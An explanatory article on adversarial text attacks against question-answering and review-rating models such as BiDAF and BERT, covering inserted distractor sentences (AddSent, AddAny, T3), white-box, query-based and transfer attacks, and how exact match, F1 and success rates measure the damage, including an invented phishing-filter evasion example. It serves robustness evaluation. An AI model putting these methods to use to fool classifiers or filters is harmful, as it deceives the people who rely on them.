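# Black-box and white-box attacks on question answering and text classification models, measured by exact match and F1

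## The two tasks, the inserted text and what the attacker can see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. One common method is to add text to a passage. The attacker wants a wrong answer if the model answers questions about the passage, or a wrong label if it sorts passages into categories. Researchers measure the damage with three metrics. Exact match is the percentage of questions whose predicted answer equals a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for words the two answers share. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the intended result.

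Those numbers depend heavily on how much of the model the attacker can see. A white-box attack uses the model's parameters (the numbers set during training) or its gradients (the rates at which its output changes as those numbers or the input change). A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs, or nothing from the model at all. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) credits *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) with starting the study of such attacks on neural networks that process text.

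### Questions and star ratings

Extractive question answering means answering a question by picking a span of words from a given passage. Much of the work on it uses SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (*SQuAD*, 2016) took 23,215 paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and paid crowdworkers to write up to five questions on each and highlight the answers in the text, which produced 107,785 question-answer pairs. They disabled copy and paste and asked workers to use their own words, so that a question would not simply repeat the sentence that answers it. For example, one paragraph explains that precipitation falls under gravity, and the answer to the question of what causes precipitation to fall is "gravity". The model is not given a list of choices, so it has to pick from all the possible spans in the passage, and a passage of 100 words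 contains 5,050.

BiDAF and BERT recur in the attack literature. *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2016) introduced BiDAF, a small network of about 2.6 million parameters. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced BERT, a Google model with 110 or 340 million parameters, trained first on a large body of unlabelled text and then on the specific task. Both models score every word of the passage as a possible start and a possible end of the answer.

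In BERT the arithmetic is short. The network turns each word *i* of the passage into a vector Tᵢ, which depends on the word, its surroundings and the question. Training on SQuAD adds two more vectors, S for starts and E for ends. The probability that the answer starts at word *i* is

P(start = i) = exp(S·Tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(S·Tⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the words in the paragraph. The same formula with E gives the end. A span from *i* to *j* scores S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ, and the model returns the highest-scoring span whose end does not come before its start. BiDAF multiplies the start probability by the end probability instead, which amounts to the same rule: the logarithm of that product is the sum of the two raw scores, minus a constant that is equal for every span in the passage.

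Each word in an inserted sentence is a new candidate for the start or end of the answer, and the attack works as soon as one wrong span outscores the right one. The model cannot decline to answer, because every question in SQuAD 1.1 has an answer in its paragraph. Sometimes the inserted sentence changes only one end of the predicted span. Jia and Liang found that in 5.0% of the single BiDAF model's failures, the predicted answer was more than 29 words long, which is longer than any true answer in their data. They attribute this to the model predicting the start and end separately, so the predicted end can move to the added sentence while the start stays where it was.

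A model's clean score is its score on the unaltered test set, and it is the baseline for every measure of an attack's damage. In December 2016, a single BiDAF model had a clean score of 77.3 F1 on SQuAD. Two years later, BERT-large, with extra training on a second set of questions, reached 91.8, slightly above the human score of 91.2.

The other task, text classification, means assigning predefined categories to free text. Star ratings are convenient for this because reviewers have already supplied the labels. In *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015) built a set of 650,000 training and 50,000 test reviews from Yelp, spread evenly over one to five stars, and a two-label version that separates negative from positive. Their best model for the five-star version got about 38% of the test reviews wrong, against 4.4% for the best model on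 the two-label version. A fair number of the wrong labels in an attack study on star ratings would therefore have been wrong without the attack.

BERT can classify text with a different last layer. It places a special marker in front of every input, uses the final vector at that marker as a summary of the whole text, and computes a probability for each label from that vector. It then predicts the most probable label. In SQuAD the model can pick the inserted words as its answer, but in classification they have to change the vector enough to make another label the most probable.

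### Why attackers add a sentence

The best-known example comes from Jia and Liang. It uses a paragraph about Super Bowl 50, where Peyton Manning, at 39, became the oldest quarterback to play in a Super Bowl. The earlier record belonged to John Elway, who won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. The task is to name the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. An ensemble of BiDAF models (several trained copies whose confidence scores are added together) answered "John Elway". After Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." to the end of the paragraph, the ensemble answered "Jeff Dean".

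The new sentence contains a quarterback, a number close to 38, a "Bowl" with a Roman numeral, and a person's name where the answer might be. It is irrelevant to the question, because the number is a jersey number and the game is a different, fictitious one. The program that produced the sentence had one stock fake answer for each type of answer, and "Jeff Dean" was the one for people.

In adversarial insertion, the attacker adds text and leaves the original words, the question and the correct answer unchanged. Attacks on image classifiers can alter the original input with noise too faint for a person to notice, because pixel values vary continuously. Words are discrete, so every edit to a passage is visible, and a small edit can change the facts. Jia and Liang compare "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" with a version that replaces "Tesla" with "Tadakatsu" and 1880 with 1881. Most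 of the words are the same, but the second sentence no longer says where Tesla went. If an attacker made that edit inside the passage and the model then changed its answer, the new answer might well be correct.

Adding a sentence makes this difficulty useful to the attacker, who wants a sentence that looks like the question but means something else. Changing a name or date is enough to produce one. This attack also tests a different weakness. Jia and Liang would call an image classifier that goes wrong on faint noise oversensitive, because its output changes even though the meaning of the image doesn't. A model that answers "Jeff Dean" is overstable, because it treats two sentences with different meanings as the same.

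The position of the inserted sentence is partly a matter of preference. Jia and Liang put it last because readers expect a paragraph to open with its topic, and because a sentence in the middle can separate a pronoun from the name it refers to. For reviews, *T3* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2019) puts it first. In one example, a furious reviewer says they "kept expecting to see donkeys and chickens walking around" and ends by calling the place awful. *T3* copies the sentence about donkeys, changes "donkeys" to "chickens", and places the copy at the start of the review. The predicted rating changes from most negative to most positive.

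*Learning to Attack* (Zang, Hou and colleagues, 2020) argues that attacks which add or rewrite whole sentences cannot guarantee that the original label still holds. This objection is stronger for reviews than for SQuAD. Adding a sentence to a paragraph does not change a quarterback's age, but a star rating sums up the entire review, so a sincere sentence of praise would be a reason to raise it. Inserting a near-copy of a sentence already in the review avoids most of this problem. The problem always arises with the many other attacks on classifiers that edit the text in place, usually by swapping words for synonyms.

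### Levels of access

The same inserted sentence can come from very different amounts of knowledge. It helps to go from least to most.

An attacker with no access to the model can only write text that should disturb any model of that type. AddOneSent, one of Jia and Liang's programs, adds a sentence chosen at random from a small pool that crowdworkers have approved, without querying the model.

An attacker who sees only the target model's final answers can test candidate sentences on it. AddSent, the main program, runs the model on each approved sentence in the pool, at most five, and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

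An attacker who can see output probabilities can search for effective text word by word. AddAny, a third program, builds a string of ten words without regard for grammar. For each position, it tries 20 random common words plus all the words of the question, queries the target model for its probabilities over answers, and keeps the word that gives the lowest expected F1. Probabilities guide this search better than final answers because they shift slightly with every change. Most single-word changes leave the final answer the same, so an attacker who saw only the answer could not tell a useless change from one that brought the model close to a mistake. The search takes thousands of queries for some questions.

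An attacker who cannot inspect the target may use a transfer attack, which means constructing the text against a surrogate model, built or borrowed to stand in for the target, and then trying it on the target. The attacker has full use of the surrogate's parameters. Wang and colleagues tested transfer in both directions between two review classifiers, BERT and a model with a different design.

An attacker with the model's full parameters and gradients can compute which change to the added text would push the output furthest in the wanted direction, make that change, and repeat. T3 works this way when Wang and colleagues run it directly on the target model.

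These levels of access are not strictly ordered. An attacker with a surrogate may know less about the target than one who can read its probabilities, and may never have queried it. The surrogate gives the attacker a complete model to practise on, and its usefulness depends on how closely it resembles the target.

Only the last level is white-box. The other four are black-box, including the transfer attack, since its gradients come from a different model. Authors divide the ground differently, however, and the same words can describe different experiments:

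| What the attacker has | Term used here | Zang and colleagues | Na and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | Black-box | Blind (black-box) | Hard black-box |
| Final answers only | Black-box | Decision-based (black-box) | Black-box |
| Output probabilities | Black-box | Score-based (black-box) | Black-box |
| A surrogate, no queries to the target | Black-box (transfer) | No separate class | Hard black-box |
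| Parameters and gradients | White-box | Gradient-based (white-box) | White-box |

The last column follows Na, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Q-FAKER*, who use "black-box" without a qualifier only for attacks that read the target's outputs. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) puts transfer attacks in a separate class because they rely on information about the target's training data. This is a fair reason not to call them black-box without explanation, since few outsiders can train a surrogate on the target's own data. Na and colleagues deliberately trained theirs on a different dataset for the same task. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), defines "white-box" more strictly, as full knowledge of the system including its training data, and uses "gray-box" for cases in between, such as an attacker who has the parameters but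 not the data.

### The attacker's goal, and why the two settings stay apart

An untargeted attack seeks any wrong output, while a targeted attack seeks a specific wrong output that the attacker chose in advance. If *f* is the model, *x′* the attacked input and *y* the correct output, the untargeted attacker needs f(x′) ≠ y, and the targeted attacker needs f(x′) = y′, where y′ is the chosen wrong output. The two goals are the same when there are only two labels, but they differ when the model predicts a rating from one to five stars. Changing the prediction for a one-star review to two stars is enough for an untargeted attack, but not for a targeted attack that aims for five stars.

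An attack on question answering can target either a specific wrong answer or a position in the passage. In some runs, Wang and colleagues chose the wording of the wrong answer in advance. When asked who ended a BBC series in 1989, their model correctly answered "Jonathan Powell" before the text was inserted and "Donald Trump", the chosen answer, afterwards. In other runs, they fixed only the position in the passage from which the answer should come and let the method choose the words there. This gave the method more freedom, and it did slightly more damage.

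Under either goal, the attacked example is valid only if a careful human would still give the original correct answer.

Researchers report white-box and black-box results separately because they measure different things. White-box results test how badly a model can fail, which ordinary testing does poorly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one in a billion inputs, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. An attacker with access to the gradients can search for failures deliberately. Black-box results estimate what an outsider can achieve, which depends heavily on the details of access. Zang and colleagues cite an attack that needed more than 2,000 queries on average to produce one altered text, and the owner of a commercial service might well notice or refuse that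 many.

The same attack method can lower F1 much more when the attacker can see the model. In Wang and colleagues' SQuAD experiments, BERT had a clean F1 of 88.6. Text optimised against BERT itself, with a fixed position as the target, lowered it to 33.2, while text optimised against BiDAF and then used on BERT lowered it only to 57.6. Reporting 33.2 as the risk from an attacker without access to BERT, or 57.6 as BERT's worst case, would be wrong by more than 24 points.

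Someone with full access to a model can also run every black-box attack, so a model that withstands every white-box attack withstands black-box attacks too. Carlini and colleagues stress that the reverse does not hold. Researchers usually cannot compute the worst case exactly, so a white-box score only reflects what one particular attack found. Some defences distort the gradients, so an attack that follows them fails while a plain search through queries still succeeds. A low score under white-box attack is therefore good evidence of weakness, provided the attacked examples are valid, but a high score may only mean that the attack was poor.

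## How exact match and F1 score an attacked answer

Wang and colleagues used the official SQuAD evaluation script to compute their scores for BERT, including the F1 scores of 33.2 and 57.6 under attack. The script compares a file of predicted answers with a file of reference answers and prints exact match and F1. It applies the same rules to attacked passages as to any others, but some rules that make little difference to the scores of ordinary answers change the scores of attacked ones a lot.

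### From a predicted answer to a score

Hugging Face keeps a public copy of the SQuAD 1.1 evaluation script. Before comparing the model's answer with the reference answer, the script converts both to lower case, deletes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and removes extra spaces. "The Denver Broncos" and "denver broncos." both become "denver broncos". The script doesn't replace punctuation with a space, so a date typed as "18th,1991" becomes the single word "18th1991".

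Exact match is 1 if the two normalised strings are identical and 0 if they are not. For F1, the script splits each string into words and counts the words they share. A word that occurs twice in both answers counts twice, and word order plays no part. With *c* shared words, *m* words in the prediction and *n* words in the reference:

precision = c / m

recall = c / n

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2c / (m + n)

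If the answers share no words, the script returns zero. Here is how four answers to the Super Bowl question score against the reference "John Elway":

| Predicted answer | Shared words | Precision | Recall | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Elway | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| quarterback John Elway | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Jeff Dean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A 40-word span containing "John Elway" | 2 | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0.095 |

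Exact match gives the last three answers zero. F1 takes off only a fifth for the unneeded "quarterback", but about nine tenths for the 40-word span, although both contain the right name and so have perfect recall. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two numbers, so a model cannot get a high F1 by returning half the paragraph. Leaving words out also lowers F1. Stanford's *CS 224N Default Final Project* (2022), a course handout, gives the example of a system that answers "Einstein" where the reference is "Albert Einstein". That answer has 100% precision, 50% recall and an F1 of 66.67%.

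Scoring most of these near misses against only one reference would be unfair. Rajpurkar and colleagues therefore had other crowdworkers answer the development and test questions again, which gave each question at least three reference answers. The script scores the prediction against every reference and keeps the highest score. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for 'Adversarial Examples for SQuAD'* includes a question about the day of the Super Bowl, with "February 7, 2016" as the reference twice and "February 7" once. A model that answers "February 7" gets an exact match and an F1 of 1. With only the longer reference, it would get an exact match of 0 and an F1 of 0.8.

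The last step is an average over all the questions, multiplied by 100. In the notation of *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), slightly simplified:

EM = (100 / N) Σ maxₖ 1[â = aₖ]

F1 = (100 / N) Σ maxₖ v(â, aₖ)

Here N is the number of questions, â is the model's answer to a question, aₖ is the *k*-th reference for that question, v is the F1 of a single pair, and 1[…] is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Every question has the same weight, regardless of answer length. A question with no prediction scores zero and still counts toward N, so a model that crashes on an attacked passage looks the same as one fooled by the attack.

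These rules are still used for newer kinds of model. PyTerrier, a toolkit that includes measures for systems answering from retrieved documents, uses the same normalisation and exact match, although such systems often write free text instead of copying a span. In work on classifiers, "F1" usually means a different calculation, based on counts of right and wrong labels.

### Partial credit before and after an attack

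People do not score 100 on either metric. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one crowdworker's answer to each question against the others, people reached 77.0 exact match and 86.8 F1 on the first version of the test set. Most mismatches came from phrases that one person included and another left out, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". BERT's clean exact match was 81.2 in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, but it may have understood the passage for some of the other 18.8% of questions.

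F1 reduces this problem but can also give wrong answers partial credit. If an attacker added a sentence about a different game on "February 9, 2016", and the model gave that date for the Super Bowl, its answer would share two of three words with the reference "February 7, 2016". Its F1 would be 0.67, the same as for the sensible answer "Einstein". The sentence that Jia and Liang's crowdworkers approved for this question puts a "Champ Bowl" on "August 18th,1991", which would score zero, though a reader would find both dates equally wrong. Because the wording of the fake answer affects how far F1 falls, it is safer to look at exact match as well for short answers like dates.

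The difference between the two scores is informative in itself. An answer that matches exactly also has an F1 of 1, so F1 minus exact match is the partial credit that all the inexact answers earned. (There is one odd exception. If the right answer is the letter "A", normalisation deletes it as an article. Two empty strings match exactly, but they share no words, so F1 is 0.)

On clean passages, BERT's F1 of 88.6 was 7.4 points above its exact match. The 18.8% of answers that were inexact account for that gap, so they averaged an F1 of 0.39 out of 1, which suggests that many were near misses. After the white-box attack that targeted a fixed position, exact match was 29.3 and F1 was 33.2. Inexact answers now made up 70.7% of the total and averaged less than 0.06, and most of them shared no words with the reference.

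As a result, F1 fell further than exact match, by 55.4 points against 51.9. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* tested models on new passages from Wikipedia, the *New York Times*, Reddit and Amazon reviews, without attacking them. Exact match fell further than F1 on all of these test sets. On the Amazon passages, exact match fell by an average of 24.8 points. Comparing the two falls is a quick first check on what went wrong. If exact match falls further, the models are giving more answers that are partly right. If F1 falls further, they are probably taking answers from elsewhere in the passage.

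### Answers that run too long

The 40-word span in the table above resembles the over-long answers that BiDAF sometimes gave when it placed only the end of the span in the inserted sentence. Answers of more than 29 words made up 5.0% of the single model's failures under AddSent and 1.6% of the ensemble's. Jia and Liang counted a failure only if the model had answered the question exactly right before they inserted the sentence.

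In the Elway paragraph, the model would have given such an answer if the start had stayed on "John" and the end had moved to "Dean". The answer would have begun with the right name, continued through Elway's victory and his job in Denver, and ended with the fake name. It would have been 31 words long, or 30 after the script deleted "the". Its F1 would be 4/32, or 0.125, and its exact match 0. These scores are hardly better than those for "Jeff Dean", although the model would have found the right place to start.

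A limit on answer length rules these spans out. Match-LSTM, another early model that Jia and Liang attacked, had such a limit, and the question-answering code in PaddleNLP, a later software library, sets a default maximum of 30. With a limit, the model returns the best-scoring span among those still allowed, which may be the correct "John Elway" or the wrong "Jeff Dean". A limit would not have changed the overall result much, because the predicted span lay in the inserted sentence in 96.6% of the failures across the four main models.

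### Averaging over attacked passages

Jia and Liang call a model's average score after the attack its adversarial accuracy. Let A be the attacker, who takes a passage *p*, a question *q*, the correct answer *a* and possibly the model *f*, and returns an altered passage p′. Then:

standard accuracy = (1 / N) Σ v(f(p, q), a)

adversarial accuracy = (1 / N) Σ v(f(p′, q), a)

v is again F1, despite the word "accuracy". The two lines differ only in the passage, so the comparison makes sense only for valid attacked examples.

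The average covers every question in the sample, including those the model already got wrong and those whose passages the attack left unchanged. When crowdworkers approved no sentence for a question, AddSent returned the original passage, and the clean score went into the average. This was probably not rare. Jia and Liang sampled 1,000 questions, and the released AddOneSent file described by Hugging Face has 1,787 entries, with original and altered passages mixed together. If all 1,000 originals are in the file, only 787 questions had an inserted sentence, and the published adversarial accuracy understates the damage on the passages that did change.

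Keeping the worst result for each question, as AddSent does, makes the damage look larger than AddOneSent's random choice. For a question with up to five altered passages p₁ to p₅, the AddSent score is

min over i of s(f(pᵢ, q), a)

where s is either exact match or F1. A minimum can never be higher than the average of the same numbers, so AddSent is always at least as damaging as a typical random choice. The single BiDAF model had a clean F1 of 75.5 on this sample, 45.7 under AddOneSent and 34.3 under AddSent. The last 11.4 points come purely from being allowed to choose.

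Some of that extra fall comes from occasional mistakes that people would make without being misled. Jia and Liang also gave the altered passages to people, whose F1 was 92.6 on the originals, 89.2 under AddOneSent and 79.5 under AddSent. With five sets of answers to choose from, the attacker has more chances to find a mistake. For example, someone who gets 4% of questions wrong through carelessness, independently each time, will get at least one of five wrong 18.5% of the time. A model's answer can also change between versions of a passage for reasons unrelated to what the added sentence is about. AddSent therefore tests whether a model answers correctly whichever sentence in the pool is added, while AddOneSent tests whether it does so with an ordinary one, so comparing one model's AddSent score with another's AddOneSent score would be meaningless.

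The released AddSent file has 3,560 entries, with several versions of many questions. Running the ordinary script over the whole file gives the wrong AddSent score, because it averages clean and altered passages together and gives extra weight to questions with many versions. The correct score comes from grouping the entries by question and taking the lowest score in each group.

### Scoring against the attacker's answer

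So far a low score has meant a successful attack, but for a targeted attack that test is too weak. Wang and colleagues therefore ran the comparison a second time with the attacker's answer, a*, as the reference:

targeted EM = (100 / N) Σ 1[f(p′, q) = a*]

targeted F1 = (100 / N) Σ v(f(p′, q), a*)

When EM and F1 compare the model's answer with the attacker's target, a higher score means a stronger attack. If the target is "Donald Trump" and the model answers "Trump", targeted EM is 0 and targeted F1 is 0.67. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) counts only exact matches with the target as successes. It calls the result the attack success rate to prevent confusion with exact match against the true answer, where a higher score means a more accurate model.

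When the attacker's answer differs from every reference, ordinary and targeted exact match together show how many of the model's answers are correct, how many are the attacker's, and how many are neither. Under T3's answer-targeted attack on BERT, 43.2% of the answers were still correct, 43.4% were the attacker's, and 13.4% were neither. For BiDAF, the shares were 21.0%, 71.2%, and 7.8%.

| Answer (% of questions) | BERT, clean | BERT, attacked | BiDAF, clean | BiDAF, attacked |
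|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches a reference exactly | 81.2 | 43.2 | 60.0 | 21.0 |
| Matches the attacker's answer exactly | – | 43.4 | – | 71.2 |
| Anything else | 18.8 | 13.4 | 40.0 | 7.8 |

This assumes that both figures for a model come from the same run. Wang and colleagues report them in separate tables and do not state in the table of targeted scores which kind of target they used. Their definition of targeted EM gives "Donald Trump" as an example, which suggests that the scores came from the answer-targeted runs. If the scores came from the position-targeted runs, the correct shares would be 29.3% and 15.0%, and the remainders 27.3% and 13.8%.

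The attack lowered exact match by almost the same amount for both models, 38.0 points for BERT and 39.0 for BiDAF. But BiDAF gave the attacker's chosen answer on 71.2% of the questions, and BERT on only 43.4%. The difference comes mostly from the 40.0% of questions that BiDAF had not answered exactly before the attack. Afterwards, only 7.8% of BiDAF's answers matched neither the correct answer nor the attacker's. Replacing one wrong answer with another leaves exact match unchanged, so only the targeted score shows this part of the attack's effect. It matters in practice because an attacker can make more use of a model that repeats chosen words than of one that fails at random.

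Quite a few of the answers in the "anything else" row are probably the right one with a word too many or too few, so the row should not be read as a count of further errors caused by the attack. BERT's F1 under this attack was 47.3, which is 4.1 points above its exact match because of partial credit. "Donald Trump" shares no words with nearly all of the references, so almost all of this credit must come from the 13.4% of answers in this row. That is about 0.31 per answer, not far below the 0.39 that BERT's inexact answers earned on clean passages. For BiDAF, the same calculation gives 0.33.

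F1 cannot be divided up in this way, because a long span that runs from the right answer into the attacker's gets some credit against both. An answer that shares no words with either scores zero on both. BERT's ordinary and targeted F1 add up to 93.8 and BiDAF's to 99.2, but the remaining 6.2 and 0.8 points are not the percentage of questions in any group.

### Using the score to guide a search

An attacker can also try to minimise F1 while building the text. The F1 of the model's top answer is a poor guide because it changes only when that answer changes. If the correct answer is "John Elway", F1 stays at 1 as long as the model ranks it first, even if "Jeff Dean" scores almost as high.

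AddAny therefore works from the model's probabilities. If P(s) is the probability that the model assigns to a span *s*, the search minimises the expected F1:

E[F1] = Σₛ P(s) × v(s, a)

This is the average F1 the model would get if it drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities. Here is an invented example with only three possible spans:

| Inserted text | P("John Elway"), F1 = 1 | P("Elway"), F1 = 0.67 | P("Jeff Dean"), F1 = 0 | F1 of the top answer | Expected F1 |
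|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.70 |
| One word changed | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Another word changed | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.46 |

The first change leaves the top answer the same but lowers expected F1 from 0.70 to 0.58, so AddAny keeps it. The next change completes the attack. Expected F1 is also a better guide than the probability of the exact answer. An attacker who only pushed down the probability of "John Elway" might end up with "Elway", which still scores 0.67. Minimising expected F1 pushes down the probability of every span in proportion to its F1 score.

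T3, which has the model's gradients, works with the raw scores for the start and end positions instead of F1.

AddAny stops as soon as the top answer has an F1 of 0. In the invented example, that happens while "John Elway" still has a probability of 0.40, and a slightly different model might well put it back on top. Nizar and Kobren (2020), in *Leveraging Extracted Model Adversaries for Improved Black Box Attacks*, describe this early stop as a kind of overfitting to the model under attack. They wanted to build the text on a surrogate model and then use it on another, so they changed the stopping rule. Their search continues until all of the *k* most probable spans have an F1 of 0:

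max over the k best spans s of v(s, a) = 0

or until it runs out of iterations, in which case it returns the text with the lowest expected F1 over those *k* spans. With *k* = 2, the search in the example would carry on past the last row, because the second most probable answer is still "John Elway".

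## How success is counted on classifiers

A classifier returns one label per input, so its answer is either right or wrong, without the partial credit that token F1 gives. Rating a five-star review as four stars counts as one error, the same as rating it one star. An attack succeeds when it changes the label in the way the attacker wants. Studies divide the number of successes by different totals, and the choice of total can make a nearly useless attack appear to work on a third of all inputs.

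### Success rates and what they divide by

With x for the clean input and the other symbols as before, two accuracies describe the model before and after the attack:

clean accuracy = (1 / N) Σ 1[f(x) = y]

accuracy under attack = (1 / N) Σ 1[f(x′) = y]

There are two common ways to count untargeted success:

success over all inputs = (1 / N) Σ 1[f(x′) ≠ y]

success over correct inputs = Σ 1[f(x) = y and f(x′) ≠ y] / Σ 1[f(x) = y]

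The success rate over all inputs is 1 minus the accuracy under attack, so it also counts inputs that the model got wrong before the attack. Suppose a model labels 70 of 100 reviews correctly. The attack makes the model mislabel 35 of those 70, and the 30 it had already mislabeled stay wrong. Accuracy under attack is 35%. The success rate is 50% over correct inputs and 65% over all inputs.

*SoundBreak* (2026), a study of attacks through audio, counts only inputs the model classifies correctly without the attack, so that the model's ordinary errors do not inflate the success rate. *RobustBlack* (2024) does the same because it compares models with different clean accuracies, and accuracy under attack mixes those differences with differences in robustness. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) instead divides by all test signals,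 which gives the same success rate only if clean accuracy is 100%.

Some researchers attack only the inputs that the model labels correctly and count the rest as wrong. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) defines accuracy under attack this way. The numbers then obey a simple rule:

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − success over correct inputs)

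In the example, 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35. The rule can fail if the attacker also adds text to the misclassified inputs, because the added text sometimes turns a wrong label into the right one.

The targeted success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the model labels y′, the attacker's chosen label. It makes sense only for inputs whose correct label is not y′. Its baseline is the share of those inputs that the model already labelled y′ before the attack, which is usually small when there are several labels.

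### F1 for each class

Often an attacker cares about only one kind of error. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) counts an attack as successful when the label changes from phishing to legitimate, since nobody gains much from the opposite change. Overall accuracy can hide such an attack if phishing is rare. Here is an invented filter on 20 phishing and 80 legitimate emails, where the attacker adds text to the phishing emails only:

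| Correct label | Labelled phishing, before | Labelled legitimate, before | Labelled phishing, after | Labelled legitimate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 18 | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| Legitimate | 4 | 76 | 4 | 76 |

A table like this is a confusion matrix. For one class, true positives (TP) are the inputs that belong to the class and receive its label. False positives (FP) receive the label wrongly, and false negatives (FN) belong to the class but receive another label. Then:

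precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

class F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Macro F1 is the plain average of the class F1 scores, so a small class counts as much as a large one.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94% | 82% |
| Phishing precision | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Phishing recall | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Phishing F1 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Legitimate F1 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Macro F1 | 0.91 | 0.65 |

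The attack gets 12 of the 18 detected phishing emails past the filter, a success rate of 67%. Accuracy falls by only 12 points, while the F1 for phishing falls by 46. The F1 for legitimate email also falls because the filter now labels 12 more phishing emails as legitimate, even though it classifies the legitimate emails as before.

Class F1 has the same formula as token F1, with correctly labelled inputs in place of shared words. But class F1 is computed from counts over the whole test set, so it can't be calculated for a single email the way token F1 can for a single question. It also depends on the mix of classes. With 800 legitimate emails instead of 80 and the same error rates, the filter would wrongly flag 40 of them, and the attack would lower the F1 for phishing from 0.46 to 0.18, though the attacker's success rate would still be 67%.

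Micro F1 is computed from the summed counts of all classes and equals accuracy when every input has exactly one label. In a three-class example from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), micro F1 is 80.0%, although the model finds only half of the smallest class. Macro F1 is usually the average of the classes' F1 scores, but *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) points out that some authors instead average precision and recall over the classes, then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. The two versions can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank classifiers differently. For the phishing filter, both give 0.91 before the attack, but afterwards the first gives 0.65 and the second 0.67.

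### T3 on Yelp reviews

The attack studies below mostly report accuracies and success rates, not class F1. Wang and colleagues trained two models on 500,000 Yelp reviews to predict each review's rating, from one to five stars, and tested them on 2,000 reviews. BERT had a clean accuracy of 0.703. The self-attentive model (SAM), a recurrent network with an attention layer, had 0.704.

Every attack added a sentence to the start of the review. The goal was to make the model predict five stars for reviews rated below three and one star for reviews rated above three. Wang and colleagues compared T3 with two earlier methods, Seq2Sick and TextFooler, which they allowed to edit only the added sentence. Seq2Sick uses gradients and was designed to attack models that turn one text into another, so they gave it a new objective. TextFooler replaces words and needs only the target model's outputs. They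 ran the transfer attacks from BERT to SAM and from SAM to BERT.

| Attack | Access to the target | BERT, targeted | BERT, untargeted | SAM, targeted | SAM, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T3 | White-box | 0.990 | 0.993 | 0.956 | 0.967 |
| Seq2Sick | White-box | 0.974 | 0.988 | 0.933 | 0.952 |
| T3 | Black-box (transfer) | 0.499 | 0.686 | 0.516 | 0.669 |
| Seq2Sick | Black-box (transfer) | 0.218 | 0.510 | 0.333 | 0.583 |
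| TextFooler | Black-box (queries) | 0.042 | 0.318 | 0.113 | 0.395 |

With white-box access, both gradient methods, T3 and Seq2Sick, score close to the maximum, so they differ little. They differ much more when their text is transferred to a model it was not built for. T3's text then moved half of the reviews to the opposite extreme, while Seq2Sick's moved 22% on BERT and 33% on SAM. The TextFooler results are probably weak evidence of how TextFooler performs in normal use, because it was designed to change the words of the original text.

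These figures are for the version of T3 that alters individual words. Another version alters the sentence as a whole, which produces more natural text but a weaker attack. Accuracy under the sentence-level version was 0.363 for BERT and 0.190 for SAM, compared with 0.007 and 0.033 under the word-level version. When Wang and colleagues asked people to judge the sentiment of reviews, accuracy was 0.95 on the originals and 0.82 with either kind of added sentence. The added sentence may therefore have misled people on roughly one review in eight, and a model that changes its label on those reviews may not have made a mistake.

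### What doing nothing would score

Wang and colleagues count an untargeted attack as successful whenever the model's label differs from the correct one, and they include all reviews, even those the model misclassified before the attack. BERT's accuracy under the word-level attack, 0.007, is exactly 1 minus the untargeted success rate of 0.993. An attacker who added nothing would score 0.297 against BERT and 0.296 against SAM.

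TextFooler's 0.318 against BERT is only 0.021 above that, or about 42 of the 2,000 test reviews. It is possible to estimate success over correct inputs from the published figures. If A is clean accuracy and U is untargeted success over all reviews, then

success over correct inputs = (U − (1 − A)) / A

This assumes that A and U come from the same reviews and that every review the model first got wrong stayed wrong after the attack.

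| Attack | BERT, all reviews | BERT, correct reviews | SAM, all reviews | SAM, correct reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.297 | 0 | 0.296 | 0 |
| T3, white-box | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.967 | 0.953 |
| Seq2Sick, white-box | 0.988 | 0.983 | 0.952 | 0.932 |
| T3, transfer | 0.686 | 0.553 | 0.669 | 0.530 |
| Seq2Sick, transfer | 0.510 | 0.303 | 0.583 | 0.408 |
| TextFooler | 0.318 | 0.030 | 0.395 | 0.141 |

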